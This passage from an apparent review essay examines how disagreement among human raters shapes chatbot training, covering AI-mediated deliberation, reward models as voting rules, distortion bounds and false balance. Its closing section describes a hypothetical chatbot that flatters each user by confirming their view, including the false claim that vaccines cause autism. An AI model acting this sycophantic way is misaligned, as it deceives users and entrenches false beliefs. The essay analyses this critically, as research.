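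The transcripts help explain the gains. In the relation task, 79 per cent of workers' reasons for changing an answer were that an argument had convinced them, and 18 per cent were that they had learned more about the rules. In the word puzzle, 28 per cent of the reasons were that the pair had agreed on what something in the question meant. Discussing a relation sentence took 225 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds to reconsider after a single counterargument.

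The researchers knew the right answers in advance and used only puzzles on which expert testers agreed. The experiments therefore show that discussion can resolve uncertainty even when voting fails, but not what happens when people want different things.

### Context for ambiguous items, discussion for disputed ones

Discussion is expensive, so developers want to know beforehand where it might help. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) asked raters to mark a range of scores they would accept instead of a single score. If two raters both accept anything from 2 to 9 on a ten-point scale, they both find the item ambiguous. If one accepts only 2 to 3 and the other only 8 to 9, each is fairly sure and they disagree. The study measured ambiguity by the average width of the ranges, and disagreement by how little they overlapped, after adjusting for wide ranges overlapping more by chance.

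When an item is ambiguous, Chen and Zhang's method adds context, such as the comment that a rude remark was replying to. For disputed items, a small group discusses the disagreement and writes a guideline for new raters to follow. Chen and Zhang tested both remedies on ratings of the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of Wikipedia comments.

| Task | Fall in ambiguity with context, most ambiguous tenth of items | Fall in disagreement with guidelines, most disputed tenth of items |
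|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Toxicity | 25.7% | 11.2% |

Each tenth contained only five items, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The guidelines had no significant effect across all the items. Context consistently reduced ambiguity, but average disagreement rose by 2 to 4 per cent, which was not significant by the researchers' standard. The researchers suggest that context may have brought out different ideas of what counts as toxic. More information can therefore reveal a conflict that vagueness had hidden.

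The fall in disagreement does not show that anyone was persuaded, because the new raters had not taken part in the discussions. They were following rules that came out of those discussions, including one that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. As in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, raters can agree because they follow the same rule, without anyone changing their own judgment.

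### Do disputes about fairness rest on facts?

People who share the same values can reach opposite moral judgments because they disagree about the facts. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for this pattern in opinions about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. They told 576 Americans that judges in Broward County, Florida, used such a program to help decide whom to release on bail, and asked whether it was fair to consider each of ten kinds of information. In a sample of 196 crowd workers, 95 per cent thought it fair to use the defendant's current charges. They split almost evenly on the defendant's personality, with 46 per cent calling its use fair and 44 per cent unfair.

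The same people rated each kind of information on eight properties:

- whether anyone can assess it reliably
- whether it is relevant to the decision
- whether it is private
- whether a person can change it by choice
- whether it can cause someone to breach bail
- whether using it can create a vicious cycle
- whether using it can harm legally protected groups
- whether membership of such a group can cause it.

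Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained one simple statistical model to predict each person's verdict from that person's ratings. It was right 88 per cent of the time for the crowd workers and 87 per cent for a sample that resembled the US population. If people had weighed the properties very differently, a single model should have failed for many of them. But people disagreed about the properties themselves, especially the causal ones. The researchers conclude that much of the dispute about fairness comes from different beliefs about the information, and that better data might settle some of it.

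The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. A model that always predicted the majority's verdict on each kind of information, without using the ratings, would be right about 72 per cent of the time among the crowd workers. The best predictor was relevance, but asking whether something is "relevant for making this decision" is close to asking whether the program ought to use it, so part of the model's success may come from people expressing the same judgment twice.

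People may also adjust their beliefs about the facts to fit their verdicts. Someone who dislikes the use of school grades may be quick to deny that grades have anything to do with crime. The researchers found that asking about fairness made little difference overall to how people rated the properties, but a person's attitudes could influence both answers without any prompting. A stronger test would be to give people good evidence about whether grades predict breaches of bail and then ask them again. If those who accepted the evidence still disagreed about using grades, they would be weighing the facts differently. Whether they would agree after unlimited reflection is a separate philosophical question.

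### Political discussion with an AI mediator

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested discussion on political questions, such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. Their system from Google DeepMind is called the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works in four steps:

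1. About five people each write a short opinion in private.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts.
3. The people rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the group ranks those.

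Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result is little evidence of how the machine would compare with professionals.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A three-to-two split scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. However, individuals reported that their view had stayed the same in 60 per cent of rounds and moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent.

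Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. The mediated statements therefore seem to have helped other groups converge, though the researchers did not compare them with ordinary conversation, in which people can reply to one another.

Some of the movement was towards whichever side was already larger. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Minority opinions had a weight of about 36 per cent in the machine's revised statements, more than minorities' 29 per cent share of the groups. Movement towards a majority does not prove that people felt pressure, because on a question with a right answer, the majority may well have the better arguments.

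A separate trial with 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population, provides better evidence because every group discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. On five questions, there was some sign that views shifted in the same direction across groups, which is hard to explain by pressure from each group's own majority. The same AI wrote all the statements, so it could have pushed everyone the same way. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the changes in opinion, which makes that less likely but does not rule it out.

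Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the original disagreements were mistakes. The developers trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, and it doesn't check facts. The 200 participants heard no expert testimony either, so a group could have converged on a shared error. Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a statement because it describes their differences fairly, even though they still disagree. They call this "settled disagreement".

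Some critics object to the goal itself, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of them. Volpe argues that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of training data, target and voting rule reflects a view of what deliberation is for. A blog post from Communications of the ACM, *Computation and Deliberation*, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. A later essay on the system, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, warns that the model that predicts people's rankings may misread those who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. A group could then appear to have reached common ground partly because the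 system misunderstood a dissenter.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants prepared for a group discussion by reflecting with an AI's guidance. In their groups, the distance between the most extreme opinions shrank by 0.56 points during the discussion, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in two other conditions. The overall direction of opinion change did not differ between conditions, so the AI did not seem to steer people towards one side. The researchers do not treat the changes as good in themselves, because opinions could change through careful thought or unwanted influence.

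*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish good influence from bad. It tests whether talking with a chatbot changes people's views in the same way as earlier deliberative polls, in which people discussed the same proposals in organised small groups. A chatbot that moved people in a different direction would be more suspect. This makes the polls the standard of good influence, although people in a poll can also persuade one another of something false.

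### When agreement or deadlock misleads

People sometimes agree because they want the discussion to end, or because they earn more by agreeing. Schaekermann and colleagues offered workers 50 cents for each case in which the whole group chose the correct answer, which gave them a reason to look for that answer but also a reason to go along with the group. They cite earlier research in which people shown where they disagreed moved closer together, for reasons ranging from real consensus to appeasement. Collecting final answers privately reduces the pressure to agree, though someone tired of arguing can still give in.

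A group can also become more uniform without anyone changing their mind, if dissenters leave. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), which tested AI suggestions for chat messages, participants could leave their group after each three-minute round. Similar selection can happen before a discussion starts. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) surveyed 1,850 Germans and found that they were less willing to join a deliberation if it was run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of the technology.

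Repeated surveys show that opinions also drift over time, particularly among people who had no firm view to begin with. A control group that answers twice without discussion shows how much change to expect anyway. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three deliberative polling events, does not estimate the effect of deliberation for one of the events because that event had no control group.

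Deadlock is just as hard to interpret, because it can have several causes. Some workers in Schaekermann and colleagues' study blamed partners who gave one-word replies. Others may have been stubborn or heard only weak arguments; in MicroTalk, workers were more than twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers wrote the arguments. Two people may also stay deadlocked because neither knows the fact that would settle their dispute.

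A developer can make the test more informative by giving the same question to many groups with different starting majorities. Suppose 20 groups of three begin two to one in favour of the warm reply to the nervous speaker, and another 20 begin two to one in favour of the blunt one. If each group ends up with its own majority's choice, conformity is the most likely explanation. If nearly all 40 choose the warm reply, the arguments probably persuaded them, although people may just not want to sound unkind in front of strangers. The developer should then ask those who switched whether they had corrected a factual belief, such as one about late practice runs. But if the groups stay divided after everyone has seen the same evidence, and each side can explain the other's reasons accurately, the members probably want different things from a chatbot.

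## What goes wrong when conflict is treated as noise?

Standard reward training does not account for people wanting different things. It still produces a winner from their comparisons, but which answer wins can depend on details that few developers would recognise as decisions about fairness, such as how many bad answers were among those compared.

### Reward training as a voting rule

A reward model learns scores that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Let P(a, b) be the share of people who prefer answer a to answer b, and let σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), the curve in the Bradley-Terry model. If people compare every pair equally often, the best scores r are those that minimise the loss

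L(r) = −Σ P(a, b) × ln σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers.

Suppose that each answer can have any score. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For r(a), this means that

Σ (over b ≠ a) [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a, b)] = 0.

Moving the shares to the other side and adding σ(0) = ½ to both sides, as if a had also tied with itself, gives

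Σ (over all b) σ(r(a) − r(b)) = ½ + Σ (over b ≠ a) P(a, b).

The right-hand side rises with a's Borda score, the average share of comparisons that a wins. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, because the sum always runs over the same set of scores. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the theorem to chatbot training in *Distributional Preference Learning*. No finite score is high enough for an answer that wins every comparison, so they add a small penalty for large scores. The theorem still holds with this penalty.

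Real reward models are more constrained, because one set of parameters has to score every answer to every question. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this constraint can make matters worse. When each score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the trained model can rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second.

### How a bad answer can decide between two good ones

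Suppose 100 annotators compare three replies. Sixty rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Share who prefer it to A | Share who prefer it to B | Share who prefer it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest reward, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B. With A's score set at 0, the best-fitting scores for B and C are about 0.31 and −1.24. These scores imply that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent do. No three scores can reproduce all three percentages, and the best overall fit reverses the majority preference between A and B because this allows a closer match on the comparisons with C. If the chatbot initially gives the three replies equally often, training with β at 10 makes it give B about 95 per cent of the time.

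Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. Nobody ranks C first, yet including it reverses the order of A and B. One of Arrow's conditions was meant to rule this out. B wins if C makes up more than a fifth of the replies that people compare, and A wins if it makes up less. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of copies of a poor reply can affect which good one wins.

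If developers train the reward model on only the majority's choice for each pair, A beats both B and C, B beats only C, and the model ranks them A, B, C. Ranking options by the number of majority contests they win is called Copeland's rule. The same 100 people's choices therefore put B first under one common way of preparing the data and A first under another.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same pattern of votes in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, with five people and three colours, and call the Borda winner counterintuitive. But B has a good claim to win, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule tends to favour compromises over polarising answers, which critics see as a bias towards blandness. Developers rarely choose knowingly between the two. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in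 Differentiable Social Choice* that preference training applies a particular voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

Annotators who understood the rule could also exploit it. If 21 of the 60 people who favour A falsely ranked C above B, B's score would fall to 0.595 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive, though it matters only if annotators know how developers will use their answers and care enough to lie.

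### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, a lapse of concentration and the instructions the annotator was following. These influences look the same in the training data, because each only changes the percentage of votes an answer gets.

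This can be harmless. Suppose each answer has an average value to people, and individual judgments depart from it by random amounts drawn from the same distribution for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the reward model then ranks answers by average value. Annotators' mistakes can fit this description, so the method can work well when disagreement reflects uncertainty about a right answer. Conflicts often don't fit it, because people's judgments vary much more about a divisive answer than about one that nobody feels strongly about.

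One example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US programme for low-income students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for students who need the money to attend college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning to detect such cases. The model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

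chance of preferring a to b = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A wide range means that something outside the text affects how people judge the answer. For a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²).

This is the share of the variation in scores that depends on the answers themselves.

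The method was tested on a public dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The model had no information about which instructions applied to which pair. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two together, so the method detected the hidden difference in instructions. On a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer above the safe one about a quarter of the time. Judging answers by the low end of their predicted range reduced this to 13 per cent in the more successful version, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points.

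The researchers knew in advance that the conflict in this dataset was between two sets of instructions. A wide range alone does not show that there is a conflict, because careless annotation could equally produce one. The method may also miss many disputes. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran tests on diverging chatbot preferences, models that predicted a range were only modestly better than chance at recognising disputed pairs.

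### How much value can be lost

Comparisons also leave out how much each person stands to gain or lose. The table gives two sets of values, on a scale from 0 to 1, either of which would produce the rankings in the example.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** value to each of the 60 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Case 1:** value to each of the 40 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Case 1:** average | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
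| **Case 2:** value to each of the 60 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Case 2:** value to each of the 40 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Case 2:** average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

In case 1, A is much better on average, but ordinary reward training picks B. In case 2, B is better, but training on majority labels picks A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed procedure for turning such comparisons into scores can always rank answers by their average value, even with unlimited data.

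Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as a ratio:

distortion = highest average value that a chatbot could achieve / average value that it does achieve.

In case 1, choosing B gives a ratio of 0.60/0.14, or about 4.3. In case 2, choosing A gives 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6. A training method's distortion is its worst ratio across all possible populations, and a distortion of 1 is perfect.

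Gölz and colleagues assume that people's choices are partly random. A person who values two answers at u(a) and u(b) prefers a with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))), where η measures how reliably choices follow values. (They write it as β, which in the formula for training stands for something else.) With η at 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one more than 99 per cent of the time, while someone who hardly cares is almost tossing a coin. The votes therefore contain some information about how strongly people feel, but not enough. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

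(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 2.5 when η is 5.

The proof relies on a population in which a small minority cares a great deal about one special answer. Suppose η is 5 and about 2.5 per cent of people value that answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values it at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority nearly always votes for the special answer, and the majority votes against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits 50–50 and the votes don't distinguish the special answer from the rest, even though its average value is about 2.5 times as high.

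Developers usually limit how far training can move a chatbot from its original behaviour, and this limit affects the results. The table gives approximate worst-case distortions when η is large, including those for Nash learning, an alternative that doesn't give each answer a single score.

| Method | No limit on change | Limited change |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least η/2 | At least η/2 |
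| Nash learning | η/2 | η/2 |
| Reward training | Between η and a multiple of η² | Grows at least exponentially with η |

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as reward training in this analysis.

The exponential result depends on people comparing a very different mix of answers from those the chatbot gives. In the proof, most comparisons involve a popular answer that the chatbot can hardly ever use. The other two answers' scores then depend mainly on how each fares against the popular one. A tiny minority that loves one of them can give it the higher score, even if the other has a much higher average value. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward training can be when people compare the same mix of answers the original chatbot produces.

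### Overconfidence about hate speech

These theorems describe the worst case. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for harm in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the posts. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (43 per cent) divided workers only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Most disputes were of other kinds, but this share is still higher than the third or less one might expect if disputes were spread evenly across the three pairs of labels.

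Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of BERT, an older language model. One learned the majority label for each post, and another learned the share of votes for each label. The third made a separate prediction for each of 106 annotators and averaged the predictions.

| | Majority labels | Shares of votes | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undisputed posts | 80% | 80% | 83% |
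| Accuracy on disputed posts | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on hate–offensive disputes | 71% | 65% | 50% |

The drop in accuracy is weak evidence of harm. A split vote makes the "correct" label harder to predict whatever caused the split, so careless annotation could produce the same drop. The overconfidence is more worrying, because a moderator who sees a confidence score of 71 per cent cannot tell from it that the annotators were divided. But averaging 106 predictions probably lowers confidence on every post, so the comparison with the third version may exaggerate the effect of majority labels.

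The dataset also contains some evidence about why people disagreed, because workers highlighted the words that justified their labels. For pairs of workers who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had. The result was at least 0.5 for 58 per cent of these pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that many of them noticed the same things but set different thresholds for hate. It does not show whether the thresholds differed because of the workers' values or because of how they interpreted the labels. Only three workers labelled each post, and Muhumuza and colleagues accept that a two-to-one split could also come from one worker misreading the post. They did not test reward models, and they present the extension to chatbot training as a hypothesis.

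### Whose ratings shape a chatbot

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained language models on conflicting human ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. The analysis accounted for differences in how harshly individuals rated, which Maurer and colleagues had found to matter in earlier data on offensiveness.

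The researchers trained seven language models with DPO on ratings from different groups. Models that learned from women's ratings gave less toxic answers than those that learned from men's. Answers were more emotionally aware when the ratings came from liberals rather than conservatives, and from white rather than Black participants. The differences were small, between 3 and 5 percentage points, but consistent across the seven models, so the choice of annotators affects how a chatbot behaves. People within each group still disagreed a good deal.

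The rule for handling disagreement had a larger effect. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings in five ways and compared the results with the untrained models.

| Treatment of differing ratings | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average them | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

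Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority votes suppress minority perspectives. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 per cent more than majority voting did. But averaging, which like majority voting reduces each answer's ratings to a single number, did nearly as well. We would expect this if much of the disagreement were noise on a five-point scale, since an average is less noisy than one person's rating and less crude than a majority vote. Using only unanimous ratings may have done poorly simply because people disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the answers, which left little to train on.

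Ali and colleagues also measured success in a way that assumes an answer to the question in dispute. They had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, score the toxicity of the trained models' answers, and they treated lower scores as better. The scores agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time. But if men and women really differ over what is toxic, a lower score from one judge does not show that the chatbot serves both groups better. The experiment gives good evidence that the aggregation rule changes a chatbot's behaviour, but much less evidence about which rule is fair.

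### Preferences for answers that nobody sees

A developer can also miss a conflict because of which replies annotators are given to compare. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the chatbot produces only secular replies for annotators to compare, the developer cannot learn from their choices that anyone wanted a religious one.

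Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this happens often. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about everyday requests to a chatbot. For each request, people chose among an ordinary chatbot answer and three others, two at opposite ends of a scale of values and one in the middle. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and another from economic and physical security to self-expression. Average scores were near the middle, but every country had many people on each side. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading language models. In English, the models' answers were nearly all on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's scores.

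That figure probably overstates the mismatch, because the main analysis left out cases where people chose the ordinary chatbot answer. The models' bias was also weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved the other way in Hindi.

The consequences for training are clearer. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four answers from one model, as developers often do to collect comparisons, the set included a traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time on average. They then tried to train models to favour given values, using a language model to choose the answer closest to those values. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers were barely distinguishable from the originals, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When they instead asked a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the models trained on those sets beat the originals about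 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

Community Alignment, a public dataset built with this technique, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. The study does not show why the 21 models answer so similarly. Reward training may contribute, but so may the text the models learned from and their developers' policies.

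### Lost knowledge

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that discarding disagreement makes systems less fair and less accurate. They use the term "perspectival homogenization" for any step in building an AI system that unjustifiably suppresses relevant disagreement. A majority vote removes a minority's view entirely, while a weighted average may only dilute it. Developers can also suppress disagreement earlier, by recruiting similar annotators, or later, by publishing a dataset without any record of who disagreed.

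Two failures of content moderation show how fairness and accuracy are connected. Some programs have flagged harmless posts in African American English as toxic, and others have missed homophobic abuse. People who knew the dialect or had experienced the abuse could have recognised these errors, but a vote among annotators who mostly lacked that knowledge would have overruled them. The people overruled would also have suffered most from the mistake. Fazelpour and Fleisher caution that belonging to a group does not guarantee such knowledge, so adding a few annotators from each demographic group may not be enough.

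This problem differs from the sameness that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found across models. The developers of several moderation programs could all ignore dissenters, and the programs could still make quite different mistakes because each reflected a different majority. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore want developers to check how they handle disagreement at each stage, as well as how the finished system performs. The team that collects the labels can record dissent even if it doesn't control the later training.

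The argument applies only to relevant disagreement, and a developer still has to decide which disagreement is relevant. The moderation examples also partly reflect missing information, not only conflicts of values.

### Where averaging works

Defenders of reward training can reply that people agree about most of what makes a chatbot useful. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the method has succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree. The theory partly supports this reply. If everyone has the same favourite answer, that answer does at least as well against every rival as any other answer does, so a reward model with unrestricted scores ranks it first.

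*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this to approximate agreement for methods related to Nash learning. Suppose the best single policy for everyone achieves an average value of 0.80, and giving each person their own favourite would raise it only to 0.82. With η at 5 and plenty of data, the paper's theorem limits the loss from learning through comparisons to about 0.03.

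They also measured distortion in real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Nash learning used one simulated comparison per person to find a single mix of coffees to serve to everyone. On average, the worst-served of six overlapping groups could have got 28 per cent more value from the best single mix for that group. In a second test, with ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" that a language model produced while playing different characters, the figure was 36 per cent. The general theory sets no limit on distortion when people always choose the option they rated higher, as they did in these tests, but the actual losses were far from catastrophic.

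Compared with serving all four coffees equally often, training raised the average value across the population but lowered it for several groups. The worst-served group could have gained only 12 per cent over that untrained mix. A developer who looked only at the average would have seen an improvement.

Another defence is a proof by Xiao and others, summarised in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), that reward training respects majority preferences if only one person labels each comparison. But the recorded "majority" for each pair is then that one person, who may well disagree with most users.

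There are also reasonable aims other than a high average. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward training tends to give less weight to extreme preferences than a true average would. This hurts the students who need Pell Grants, but it also limits the influence of a small group with intense and dangerous demands.

Averaging is therefore easiest to justify for questions where people want much the same thing. But a developer who keeps only the majority's label for each comparison cannot tell which questions those are.

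## What goes wrong when error is treated as conflict?

A developer worried about silencing minorities could keep every judgment and give each a share of the chatbot's output. This would help the students who need to hear about Pell Grants, but it would also give a share to judgments from people who misread the question, clicked at random or believe something false.

### Mistakes with a share of the output

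Some methods train a model to give each answer as often as people give it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, write this goal as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where P_M is the chance that the model gives answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people in group g who give it. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators add up a restaurant bill correctly and 10 get it wrong. A model that meets this goal gives the wrong total to one user in ten, whereas a model trained on the majority's answer would get it right every time.

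The same thing can happen in less obvious cases. In the VariErr dataset, a typical annotator later rejected about 7 per cent of their own answers. A model that learned to reproduce every label would reproduce these rejected answers too.

Kraus and Kroll criticise the view that all annotators' responses to a subjective task are equally valid. They object that labels always contain some noise. In one of their examples, annotators pick out sentences that pass judgment on religion. Someone who picks "Easter is a Christian holiday" has probably made a mistake, but people could reasonably disagree about a sentence that pities some suffering men and ends "Bless them!"

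Variety in a model's answers is not a reliable sign of success. Wu and Bodhwani point out that varied answers may reflect real disagreement among people or just the model's own uncertainty, which no human opinion supports. When people strongly agree, they argue, a model should give much the same answer every time. A developer who rewarded variety for its own sake could make a chatbot worse at arithmetic and mistake the change for progress in representing people.

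### Opinions that nobody holds

Random answers from people with no opinion do more harm when developers split people into small groups and fit the chatbot to each one.

Suppose nobody has a view on some question and everyone answers by tossing a coin. The developer has 20 groups of ten people each. The chance that a group splits at least seven to three, in either direction, is

2 × (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.34.

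About seven of the 20 groups will therefore seem to have a clear preference. A chatbot that adapted to these preferences would treat people differently because of coin tosses. With 100 people in each group, the chance of a split of at least 70 to 30 is below one in 10,000.

Wu and Bodhwani warn that dividing people into smaller groups can turn a lack of evidence into artificial differences between them. They also note that a model may react strongly to a group's name and exaggerate differences that its members don't report. The result is closer to a stereotype, even though it looks like respect for diversity.

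### Settled facts presented as open

False balance means presenting a question as open, with comparable sides, when the evidence favours one side. The term comes from criticism of journalists, who often quote one expert from each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this practice misleads people even when they know exactly how many experts hold each view.

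In one experiment, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed with it. About half also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
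| Letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| Raising the federal minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

The comments made people see less agreement among the economists on the first two statements, but had little effect on the other two. People who read the comments were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough on the first two to guide government policy. Showing the percentages before or after the comments made no significant difference to the perceived agreement.

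Koehler found a similar effect with films. People estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films from a count of positive, mixed and negative reviews, and some also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews. When the excerpt readers had to rate each excerpt first, their average estimate for the good films was 84 out of 100, compared with 89 for people who saw only the counts. Estimates for the mediocre films hardly changed. The effects were small, and reading excerpts did not always make estimates significantly less accurate. But one would expect small effects when people have the exact figures in front of them, which readers of the news seldom do.

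Koehler's experiments don't show which of several possible explanations is right. People may not allow for the fact that someone chose a comment because it was unusual. They may take two opposing comments as a sign of two camps of similar size, or conflict may make them feel less sure of everything. The experiments measured what people thought the experts believed, and used topics on which few people have strong feelings.

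Other experiments have used more controversial subjects. Northwestern University (2022) reports that false balance made people doubt the scientific consensus on issues like climate change, and sometimes wonder whether an issue was worth taking seriously. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement emphasising the expert consensus. *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions* (2016) found that telling people how expert opinion is divided can reduce some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create. Such statements seem to help, although Koehler's results suggest that they don't remove the whole effect.

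A chatbot that answers a question about carbon taxes with one list of arguments for and another against uses the same format as Koehler's misleading condition. Koehler did not test chatbots, and a chatbot's user can ask which side the evidence favours, but many won't ask if the layout already makes the sides look equal. Koehler mentions showing comments in proportion to their support as a possible remedy, but on the carbon tax this would mean about 46 comments in favour for each one against. Beginning the answer with a sentence about the weight of the evidence is more practical.

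Expert agreement does not make every part of a question factual, though. The economist who disagreed about taxi prices thought the policy was probably good, but objected that efficiency is not the same as welfare and that some people would lose. That objection is partly about whose losses count. A developer who dismissed the 4 per cent who disagreed as mistaken would be treating a conflict as an error.

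### Each user hears their own opinion

A chatbot can also reflect a wide range of views by agreeing with everyone. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that researchers working on pluralistic alignment have overlooked this problem because they mostly study a model's answers across all users rather than what happens within a conversation.

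Suppose 70 per cent of users correctly believe that vaccines do not cause autism, and 30 per cent believe that they do. A chatbot that tells each user they are right will deny the link 70 per cent of the time and affirm it 30 per cent of the time, matching the split among users. But no user will hear an opposing view from it, and 30 per cent will have a false belief confirmed.

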